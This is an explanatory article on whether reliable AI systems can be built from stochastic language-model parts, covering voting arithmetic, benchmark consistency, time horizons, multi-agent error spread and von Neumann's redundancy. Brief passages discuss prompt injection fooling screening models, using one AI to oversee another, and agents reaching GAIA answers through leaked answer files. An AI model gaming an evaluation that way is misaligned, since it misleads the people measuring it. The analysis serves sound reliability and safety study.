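# Whether AI systems can be made reliable by combining stochastic components

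## Randomness, reliability and the arithmetic of combining parts

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The same request can produce different text each time, and some of that text is wrong. Engineers still build larger systems out of these models. They build agents by connecting a model to tools, such as a web browser or a company database, and letting it work through a task in many steps. They also run several models and take a vote, or use one model to check another's output. People who build and study these systems disagree about whether, and under what conditions, the whole can be more dependable than the models inside it.

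A stochastic component is a part whose output for a given input can differ from run to run, such as a sampled language model or a human judge. A deterministic part always gives the same output for the same input and state, but that output can be wrong. Reliability is the probability that a system does what is required on the cases it will actually encounter.

Reliability engineers define reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system will do its job without failing for a stated time in stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, find each part of that definition hard to apply to agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. It may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, so there is no settled mix of cases (the operational profile)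 over which to calculate a probability. The software around it also keeps changing. Any reliability figure for an agent therefore applies only to a particular set of tasks and pass mark.

### Where the variation comes from

Much of the variation is deliberate. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less probable tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, which in principle removes the randomness.

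In practice, services still return different answers at temperature zero. Horace He's September 2025 post for Thinking Machines Lab, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traces the cause. Computers store the numbers in a model's calculations to limited precision, and rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. He points out that repeating the same matrix multiplication on a graphics processor gives results identical to the last bit, which counts against the common explanation that the processor's many cores finish, and therefore add, in an unpredictable order.

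A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of that batch changes. The server's low-level routines split up their sums differently depending on the batch size, which can change the rounding. Users can't control how busy the server is, so to them the rounding is effectively random. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and all the later text then builds on a different token.

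To measure the effect, He asked one model (Qwen3-235B, from Alibaba) to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

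He then rewrote the three operations whose sums depended on the batch so that the order of addition stayed the same at every batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. On a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to process 1,000 requests of about 100 tokens each. The deterministic version took 55 seconds, or 42 seconds (about 60% longer than the standard software) after work on one of the three routines. The company had made no great effort to optimise this code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a second serving system that adopted the approach within weeks.

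The fix removes only one source of variation. A service running at a temperature above zero still samples its output at random unless it also uses a set random seed, and an agent still deals with users, websites and tools whose behavior changes from day to day.

### A system can be consistent and wrong

Both continuations in the Feynman experiment are true, because Queens is part of New York City. The model's output varied at that token but was acceptable every time. If the most probable continuation had been a wrong birthplace, the deterministic version would have printed the same mistake 1,000 times.

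Real agents show the second pattern too. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which Rabanser's group maintains, the lowest-ranked of 15 agents completes 16.7% of its tasks but has an outcome consistency of 0.80. On this scale, 1 means that every task ends the same way on every run, and 0 means an even split between success and failure. An agent in the middle of the table completes 50.3% of its tasks but scores only 0.55 for consistency. The weaker agent scores higher mostly because it fails the same tasks repeatedly.

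Random error varies between runs on the same case, while systematic error recurs in the same direction. The expected squared error of an estimate is the sum of its variance, which measures random error, and the square of its bias, which is the systematic error. Averaging n independent runs divides the variance by n and leaves the bias unchanged, so the benefit of running a model more often depends on how much of its error is random.

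*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits language models' error on multiple-choice questions into bias and variance. The share of error that comes from variance rises with the length of the model's reasoning, which affects that share more than model size does. This is mildly encouraging for redundancy on long problems. But bias also grew in absolute terms on questions that drew longer reasoning, so combining many votes would still leave more error on those questions than on ones that drew shorter reasoning.

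Distinguishing random from systematic error takes some care. In one category of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical work, 11 of 13 agents did not get all three attempts right on any task. The benchmark's analysis interprets this as recurring failure. That may well be correct, but the figure alone does not establish it, because an agent with a one-in-five chance of success on every attempt would get all three right less than 1% of the time. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which covers medical reasoning over patient records, provides a cleaner test. It counts the cases on which all attempts agree and separates those with the right verdict from those with the same wrong one, which directly measure systematic error.

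### Two formulas

Suppose a task needs n steps in a row. Each step succeeds with probability p, the steps fail independently, and no later step repairs an earlier mistake. The whole task then succeeds with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.95 and n = 20, this is about 36%. For the whole task to succeed 95% of the time, each of the 20 steps would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

Now suppose that three components answer the same yes-or-no question and the system takes the majority answer. If each errs with probability e, independently, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or when all three do:

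3e²(1 − e) + e³

For e = 0.1, a majority of three errs with probability 0.027 + 0.001, or 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single component. A majority of five errs about 0.9% of the time. But if each component errs 60% of the time, a majority of three errs 64.8% of the time and a majority of five about 68%. Voting amplifies whichever answer the components already lean towards, so it reduces errors only when each component errs less than half the time.

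Both formulas can apply to one system. If three independent components vote at every step of the 20-step chain, each step's failure rate falls from 5% to 0.725%, and the chain's success rate rises from about 36% to about 86%. This requires three times as many component runs. Much of the enthusiasm for redundancy rests on arithmetic like this, which holds only if the system can compare the outputs, the combining rule does not itself fail, and, most importantly, the components err independently. If all three always err on the same cases, voting does not improve the chain's success rate.

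The break-even point applies to each task separately. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. If each task has only one possible wrong answer, the majority formula raises the agent's success rate on the easy tasks from 80% to 89.6% but lowers it on the hard ones from 20% to 10.4%, so the overall average falls to about 30%. Predicting whether voting will help therefore requires knowing how errors are spread over the tasks, not just the average error rate.

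### Measuring reliability over repeated runs

Three measures are now common when each task is run several times. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k do. Pass@k suits settings where someone can recognise a good attempt and discard the rest. Pass^k is closer to what a customer needs from an agent that issues refunds unattended.

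*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to succeed in all three attempts at a task instead of just one. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran every task 20 times. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 office tasks in retail, hotel booking, car insurance, banking support and staff support. An agent talks to a simulated customer, uses the company's tools and follows its written policy. Fixed checks then examine the final state of the database. An agent may take a different route on every attempt and still pass, as long as the right records change and no others do.

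| Model | Average success | Success on all 20 attempts | Average on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | about 36% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 46.89% | about 22% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | about 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% | about 46% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, is the average success rate on the tasks that the model did not solve every time. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same overall average, so an evaluation that reported only that figure would show little difference between them. But Astra solves almost half the tasks every time and does badly on the rest, while Kimi-K3 succeeds about half the time on most of the benchmark. An operator who could tell in advance which tasks Astra always solves could give it those and leave the rest to people.

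If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every task and its attempts were independent, it would succeed 20 times in a row on about 0.03% of tasks. It did so on 47.53% because the tasks differ so much in difficulty for it. Raising an average score to the power k can therefore badly understate how often an agent repeats its successes.

More runs make such estimates sharper only up to a point. With M tasks and N runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu write the variance of the average score as

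(τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/N) / M

where ρ is the agent's true success probability on a task and τ² is the variance of ρ from task to task. Extra runs shrink the term with N in it. The τ² term shrinks only with more tasks, and neither kind of effort corrects a test whose mix of tasks is unlike the mix in use.

Rabanser and colleagues made the most systematic attempt so far to measure more than success rates. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, they defined twelve measures under four headings: consistency between runs, robustness to faults and rewording, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results), and safety (how bad the failures are). For each task, they estimate the success rate p̂ over repeated runs and score outcome consistency as (2p̂ − 1)². This equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed variance, p̂(1 − p̂), to its maximum of one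 quarter. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five have the same outcome, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if the split is three to two.

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that need web browsing and file handling. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the study used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that earlier reviewers had found free of errors. Each task ran five times at temperature zero, so the remaining variation came from server arithmetic and similar causes. Reasoning models do not let users set the temperature, so they ran with their makers' settings, which left some random sampling.

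Outcome consistency was modest for every model. Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning disrupted many agents, but injected technical faults mostly did not. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy climbed steadily but the combined reliability score rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The paper suggests this is because larger models have more ways of solving a task. Part of the effect may also come from the consistency formula, which gives a perfect score for a task that an agent always fails.

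That feature also matters for the headline result. The combined score deliberately leaves out accuracy, because it was meant to measure what accuracy misses. But on the plain definition of reliability, an agent whose success rate rises from 50% to 80% on representative tasks has become more reliable, even if its consistency score stays flat. Rabanser and colleagues address a related objection, that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They agree that this is true of a model that never fails, but reply that current models are far from that and that two equally accurate models can fail in very different ways, as Astra and Kimi-K3 do on Thinkingbox.

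The published results replace those in a preprint covering 14 models, which used a variance estimate that was too large by a factor of K/(K − 1) for K runs, so every task without a unanimous outcome scored zero. Four readers independently noticed the mistake. Princeton's tracker explains the correction and describes several ways agents had been able to reach GAIA's answers, including through copies of the answer file online. The team has since blocked these routes. The update added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 was more reliable by the tracker's measure. The evidence still covers only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and testing at temperature zero may make agents that need some randomness to do their best work look better than they are.

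People draw four lessons from this. Some hold that every stochastic part adds another chance of error, so long chains of them are bound to be unreliable. Others hold that redundancy can correct chance errors and make a dependable system from undependable parts, as engineers have done with other components. A third group argues that the proper standard is human judgement, which is variable and often wrong, so a system need only do as well as the people who would otherwise do the work. A fourth holds that reliability must come mainly from deterministic checks and limits, because votes and judges are not enough.

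## The view that adding stochastic parts adds error

People who hold this view usually begin with the chain formula. *Reducing Error Compounding in GenAI Systems* (Guglielmone Nemi, 2026) describes a hypothetical job that takes four model calls, each right 95% of the time, so the whole job comes out right about 81% of the time. Replacing the two middle calls with ordinary code that works 98% and 97% of the time, and raising the last model call to 96%, brings the total to about 87%. The numbers are illustrative, and nearly one percentage point of the gain comes from the improved model call.

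He advises engineers to ask whether code could do each step. A model can write that code once and the engineer can test it, which is cheaper and safer than having a model work out the same logic on every run. He grants that code also fails, but it does so for a limited set of reasons, such as a timeout or a missing field, and in the same way each time, so someone can find and fix the fault. A crash also doesn't give the next step a convincing but wrong version of what the user wanted.

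Stack Overflow's *Reliability for unreliable LLMs*, from June 2025, collects similar advice from people who build such systems. Jeu George, who runs the software company Orkes, says nobody needs an agent to send an email when an ordinary programming interface already does it. Amr Awadallah of Vectara guessed that models' rate of made-up statements, then 0.8% to 0.9% for the best of them, would stop improving at around 0.5%. If each step in a 100-step chain failed 0.5% of the time, all 100 would succeed only about 61% of the time.

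The broadest version of the argument comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who has applied the formula to single tokens since 2023. If each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, a text of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer would be correct about 37% of the time. LeCun concluded that models that write one token at a time need a major redesign.

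The formula's assumption that no later step repairs an earlier mistake is often false. A model can write a wrong line of algebra, see that the result makes no sense and go back. An agent that writes code can run it, read the error message and change the code. If each step of a 20-step task goes wrong 5% of the time but the agent repairs 80% of its mistakes, each step has a 1% chance of leaving an unrepaired mistake. The task then succeeds about 82% of the time, compared with 36% without repairs.

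Repair can also do damage, because an agent may "correct" something that was right. If it repairs a share r of its errors and spoils a share b of its good steps, a step succeeds with probability

(1 − e)(1 − b) + er

With e at 5% and r at 80%, repair helps only if b is below about 4.2%. The rarer the original errors, the fewer needless changes it takes to cancel the benefit. How much errors compound in practice therefore depends on how well agents recover during long tasks.

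### Half-lives and time horizons

The most studied evidence on long tasks comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating an agent's success rate to the time a person needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. According to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), the horizon measures how much human labour the agent can replace at that success rate, not how long it can work alone, and agents usually work much faster than people.

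Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for these curves. He borrowed it from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until something fails. The hazard is the chance of failing in the next moment, given success so far. If the hazard is the same for every minute of human work, success falls off like a decaying radioisotope:

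S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is the 50% horizon, which acts as the agent's half-life. At the 80% horizon, S(t) = 0.8, so t/h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 19 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 52 seconds. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

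The model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord thought close enough to the model's 0.322 given the noise. He read the fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks which must all succeed, and that agents were "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". People did better on long tasks than the model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which under the model implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may repair more of their failed subtasks, or that the curve may combine results from people of different ability.

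Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, whose second parameter, k, lets the hazard change as the task goes on. A k of 1 gives Ord's constant hazard, and a k below 1 means the hazard falls. For every model, k was below 1. This convinced Ord, who withdrew the constant hazard in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He put k at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people.

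The change raises predicted success on long tasks and lowers it on short ones. With k at 0.6, the agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 20% of four-hour tasks, compared with 6% under a constant hazard. But its 80% horizon would shrink from 19 minutes to 9, and its 99% horizon to about three seconds. Ord notes that METR's type of curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, so he calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

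*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a falling hazard in the curves can't support the conclusion that agents recover from mistakes, or that the dangerous part of a task comes early, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and eight hours on the other half. It completes 58% of one-hour tasks, 45% of two-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks. A single constant hazard fitted to the one-hour figure would predict 34% and 12% for the other two. The agent's hazard is constant within each task, but the decline slows because nearly all the long tasks it completes are of the easier kind. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

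Repeated runs of the same task help separate the two explanations. In Zhao's model, if the hazard is constant, an agent succeeds twice in a row on a task of a given length as often as it succeeds once on a task twice as long. If the hazard rises during a task, the two successes in a row are more common than the single success on the longer task. Zhao applied this test to METR's run-by-run data and found evidence of a rising hazard for all five frontier models in the older release, the opposite of what Hamilton and Ord had inferred. The result depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and in the newer release it varies with how METR obtained its human times. It may also mean only that human time is a loose measure of how hard a task is for an agent.

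Zhao also cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, every run ends the same way. If the runs were independent, this would happen in only about 60% of sets. The finding counts against the simplest form of the compounding argument, in which a long task fails because one of its many steps happened to go wrong. Many failures on METR's tasks recur on the same tasks, as they do for the consistently unsuccessful agents on Princeton's tracker.

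In May 2026 METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. If the hazard were constant, the 80% horizon would be at least 5 hours 9 minutes, so this model's 80% horizon, too, is shorter than Ord's original formula predicts. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that choices in the analysis affect the results more as models approach the limit of what the tasks can measure. Correcting one mistake in the fitting lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

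The 80% figures are also ambiguous. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* separates the success rate on a task of average difficulty for its length from the success rate on a task picked at random. The second is lower, because very hard tasks pull the average down by more than very easy ones raise it. For one model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, a reply to the analysis gives an 80% horizon of 110 minutes on the first definition and 5 minutes on the second, compared with 42 minutes by METR's own method. An operator who can't tell in advance which tasks are hard faces a success rate closer to the second.

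Even so, the growth in these horizons counters the strong form of LeCun's argument. The 50% horizon rose from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 to at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. If the chance of failure per minute of human work is constant within a task, it fell at least sixteenfold. The 80% horizon rose about twelvefold. These ratios are rough because METR changed its tasks and its fitting in between, but the error rate that LeCun's formula takes as given has clearly fallen. The curves don't show whether it fell because agents make fewer mistakes or because they repair more of them.

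### Mistakes that later parts take as fact

The chain formula treats failures at different steps as independent. People who distrust chains of agents often make the stronger claim that an early mistake makes later ones more likely, because the next agent receives it as an established fact. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tested this directly by planting one error in the instructions of the first agent in a group and tracking what share of the agents adopted it. In workflows arranged as a chain, the error passed from one agent to the next.

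The paper's model resembles a model of an epidemic. Each contact with an agent that has adopted the error gives another chance of adopting it. If an agent has a 30% chance of adopting the error from each such contact, and the contacts are independent, three contacts raise the chance to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A mistake can therefore spread faster among agents that talk to many others than along a chain. The experiment measures what happens once an error exists, but not how often errors arise. Planting the error in an agent's instructions may also make it harder to doubt than another agent's mistake would be, since agents are supposed to follow their instructions.

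*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline of agents that had to estimate a probability. The later agents settled on a confident figure without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another case from the same experiments, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the numbers now quoted most often for this effect. The team, from Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four kinds of group on six benchmarks. In an independent group, the agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In a centralised group, a lead agent assigns and reviews the work. In a decentralised group, the agents debate with each other, and a hybrid group has both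 a lead agent and some debate. The models ranged up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and every design had the same total token budget.

| Design | Error amplification in the traces | Average success | Failed tasks relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
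| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The factors in the second column, including the 17.2 for independent groups, estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' logs. They don't measure how often groups fail compared with a single agent. That ratio is in the last column, calculated from the average success rates, and for independent groups it is 1.18. Kim and colleagues give a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for groups of agents. A single agent already fails 53.4% of the tasks, so no design could fail more than 1.87 times as often.

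A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) leads to the same conclusion in a different way. Suppose n agents work on separate subtasks, each fails with probability p, and one surviving error spoils the result. The group then fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than np, so it fails at most n times as often as one agent. Kim's main comparison used groups of at most four, which by this formula would fail at most four times as often as one agent, but the theorem's text cites error-amplification factors of 17.2 and 4.4.

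The amplification factors also did not predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for the other measures of coordination (p = 0.66). The kind of task mattered much more. On financial analysis, where agents could study filings, news and operations in parallel, centralised groups raised average success from 34.9% to 63.1%. On a planning benchmark set in the game Minecraft, every kind of group did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. In some of those groups, two of the three agents had nothing useful to do. Because the token budget was fixed, messages between agents also used tokens that could have gone to reasoning, so part of the loss comes from each agent reasoning less rather than from errors passed between agents.

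Extra agents removed some errors and created others. Single agents lost track of earlier information in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, and a lead agent cut this to 8.3%. But 12.4% of cases in hybrid groups had coordination failures, such as misread messages or conflicting assignments, which a single agent can't have. On average across all benchmarks and designs, groups did 0.3% worse than single agents, but results varied enormously in both directions. These findings support choosing the arrangement to suit the task and give little support to a general rule that more agents mean more error.

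In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 logs from seven multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 types. The systems' failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. System design accounts for 44.2% of the failures, misalignment between agents for 32.3%, and missing or poor verification for 23.5%. Many of the models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the failure rates are out of date, though the types of failure may still apply.

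The largest category of failures in that study includes badly specified roles, which mislead an agent on every run and which better engineering can fix, so it isn't random error accumulating from step to step. The second category fits the compounding view better, since these failures arise only when agents work together. But the study examined only groups of agents, so its percentages can't establish how many of the same tasks a single agent would have failed. The evidence does support the more modest conclusion of *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) that interactions can cause a failure even when every part works as designed, so checking each part can't replace checking the whole.

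### Checking the checker

A model added to check another model's work can also be wrong, so a sceptic will ask what checks the second model. Willison (2022), in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, made this objection about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in the text a model reads. People had proposed using another model to screen the incoming text, or to inspect the output before anyone received it. Willison admitted that he didn't know how to solve the problem but was "very confident that adding more AI is not the right way to go". The screening model also has to read the attacker's text, so a clever enough attack may fool both models.

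Willison's objection concerns attackers, and he doesn't extend it to every kind of failure. The Economist argued that engineers should build on language models as Victorian engineers built with uncertain materials, by allowing for tolerances and adding redundancy. In *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, Willison (2025) mostly agreed with that argument.

In *Godzilla Strategies*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues against relying on one powerful AI to save people from another. The essay opens with a passage by the computer scientist James Mickens, who compares using software to correct hardware errors to "asking Godzilla to prevent Mega-Godzilla from terrorizing Japan". Wentworth thinks the mayor of Tokyo should be very reluctant to accept such a plan, however many reasons the experts give for expecting the monsters to keep each other in check.

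A commenter replied that software corrects hardware errors all the time. His company's software stores checksums, which are short numbers computed from the data, and recomputes them later to detect changes. It also spreads data over several disks with enough extra information to rebuild what a broken disk loses. He says this works pretty well. So Mickens's joke is wrong about the case it describes. The analogy with AI is limited, though, because a language model's mistake can look just like a correct answer, while a disk fault doesn't produce a plausible false record with a matching checksum. Recomputing a checksum is also much simpler than the work it protects, but judging an essay or a plan isn't generally much simpler than writing one.

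*Utilizing AI for alignment*, a write-up of a discussion with Wentworth, offers a different reply. Its author, who favours using weaker AIs to help align stronger ones, points out that researchers already depend on AI whenever they use Google Search, which runs a language model. But a researcher reads the search results and can ignore a bad one, whereas no one reviews the decision of a model that has the final say over another model's output.

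Checking stochastic parts with other stochastic parts need not lead to an endless regress, because a few imperfect checkers can make accepted errors rare. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases and a checker accepts 20% of the wrong outputs. Accepted errors then fall to 2% of cases. A second checker with the same rate reduces them to 0.4% and a third to 0.08%, if each misses errors independently of the others. Checkers also reject some correct outputs. If each independently rejects 5% of them, three together reject about 14%.

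However, if all the checkers miss the same fifth of the errors, accepted errors stay at 2% no matter how many checkers there are. An attacker makes this worse by searching for inputs that every checker misses.

The regress also returns in measuring a false acceptance rate, because that requires knowing which outputs were wrong. If another model supplies those labels, its mistakes affect the measured rate. Cemri and colleagues faced a small version of this problem when they used a language model to label their 1,642 logs. They could test the model's labels against human ones, because they had first built the categories by working through 150 logs with human experts, whose labels agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement).

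## The view that redundancy makes a reliable whole from unreliable parts

Early computers contained thousands of vacuum tubes, any of which could misfire. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, worked out how such machines could still give dependable results. The work began as five lectures at the California Institute of Technology and was published in 1956.

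He started from the problem that worries today's sceptics. A simple memory circuit keeps one bit by passing its output back to its input. If it flips the bit by mistake with probability e on each cycle, the chance that the bit is still right after s cycles is

½ + ½(1 − 2e)ˢ

With e at 1%, this probability is about 57% after 100 cycles, barely better than a coin toss. Gács (1986), building on von Neumann's work, concluded that stored information decays during a computation unless the machine actively maintains it.

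### Von Neumann's majority element

To maintain information, von Neumann used a part with three input lines that outputs whatever signal most of them carry. Suppose all three should carry the same signal, and each is wrong with probability h, independently of the others. By the majority formula, at least two are wrong with probability 3h² − 2h³. The part itself can also fail, outputting the opposite of the majority with probability e, independently of its inputs.

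The output is then wrong in two cases: the majority is wrong and the element works, or the majority is right and the element fails. Adding the probabilities of the two cases gives the output's error:

h′ = (1 − e)(3h² − 2h³) + e(1 − 3h² + 2h³) = e + (1 − 2e)(3h² − 2h³)

Three independent copies of this output can then feed another majority element, and so on. With e at 1% and h starting at 10%, the error falls to 3.7% after one stage, 1.4% after two and 1.06% after three, then settles at 1.03%. Errors do not accumulate because each stage removes most of the errors it receives and adds only about 1% of its own.

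The levels at which the error can settle are the solutions of h′ = h. One solution is h = ½, where the output carries no information. The other two are

h = ½(1 ± √((1 − 6e)/(1 − 2e)))

These solutions are real numbers different from ½ only if e is below 1/6. Then any starting error below one half moves towards the lower solution, which is about e + 3e² when e is small. If e is 1/6 or more, each stage moves the output closer to a coin toss, however good the original inputs were. Near the threshold the method still works but achieves little. With e at 8%, the error settles at nearly 11%.

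The output error also never falls below e, because the last element fails with that probability even when its inputs are perfect. In systems built from language models, the last element is the combining rule. Its e is close to zero if ordinary code counts identical answers, but may be higher if another model reads the answers and picks one. If a model finds the majority of three components and gets it backwards 5% of the time, an error of 2.8% rises to 7.5%.

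Von Neumann's threshold of 1/6 assumes that every element receives three copies of the same signal. A computing machine must also combine different signals, and errors add up where it does. His complete design alternates stages that combine different signals with stages that receive three copies of one signal. It tolerates element failure rates only up to 0.73%, though he noted that a more elaborate version could relax this limit. The design also roughly triples the number of parts with each step added to the calculation. A calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts, more than his estimate of the number of electrons in the universe.

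He therefore proposed a second design, which he called multiplexing. A bundle of lines carries each signal. If at least 93% of the lines are on, the bundle means yes, and if at most 7% are on, it means no. After each operation, a restoring stage shuffles the lines and pushes the bundle back towards all on or all off. If each element fails 0.5% of the time, an operation on bundles of 1,000 lines goes wrong about 2.7% of the time. With 20,000 lines, the probability is below one in 10¹⁷. A computer with 2,500 tubes, each switching every five microseconds, would need bundles of about 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors. Multiplexing avoids the floor on the error rate because no single element decides the output, but whoever reads the output has to accept bundles in which some lines are wrong.

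Von Neumann assumed that parts fail independently, though he knew this was unrealistic. He wrote that real malfunctions depend on the state of the network and on each other, and that a part's chance of failure varies with its inputs, age and surroundings. The shuffling matters because errors can depend on each other, and he warned that without it the network could amplify them instead of cancelling them.

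### Condorcet's jury theorem

The question about vacuum tubes also applies to voters. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved a theorem about groups that choose between two options, one of which is correct. *Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states the theorem for a group that decides by majority vote and whose members meet two conditions. The first is competence, which means that each member has the same probability p of being right, and p is above one half. The second is independence, which means that whether one member is right does not affect the probability that the others are.

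Under these conditions, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right than that of a smaller one, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. This assumes that groups have an odd number of members, which avoids ties. If p is 51%, the majority is right 51.5% of the time in a group of three, about 74% in a group of 1,001 and about 98% in a group of 10,001.

Dietrich (2008) argued that no single notion of probability justifies both conditions, competence and independence, at once. Across many questions, some easy and some misleading, a voter may be right on most of them, which satisfies competence. But voters tend to go wrong on the same misleading questions, so their errors are not independent. For one particular question, once its difficulty and the evidence are fixed, the remaining differences between voters may well be independent. But if that question is misleading,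 each voter is probably wrong, which violates competence.

This applies almost exactly to repeated runs of one language model. If the software draws each run's tokens separately, the runs on a fixed input are independent. But the model may not be right more than half the time on that input, which is why voting made the agent in Milletarì and Kundu's example less accurate overall. Such a model's success rate varies from case to case. People usually describe this by saying that its errors are correlated, which is equally accurate.

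In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters it represented, so repeating the run removed almost none of its errors.

In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann separate two conclusions that people draw from such theorems. They consider the claim that huge groups are infallible to be an artefact of unjustified assumptions. The more modest claim, that larger groups are more reliable, holds under better assumptions. For an engineer, this means that extra votes can reduce the error without bringing it close to zero.

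### Voting until one answer leads

The most ambitious application of these ideas to language models is MAKER. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues built it at Cognizant AI Lab, part of an IT services company, and describe it in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They point out that bits constantly flip in computers and communication links, but error correction lets users treat those machines as deterministic. They wanted people to be able to treat language models the same way, without waiting for better models.

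Their test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

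MAKER uses a separate model call for each move. The call receives a written strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and it returns the next move and the resulting position. The input omits the rest of the history, so a long record of earlier moves cannot degrade the output.

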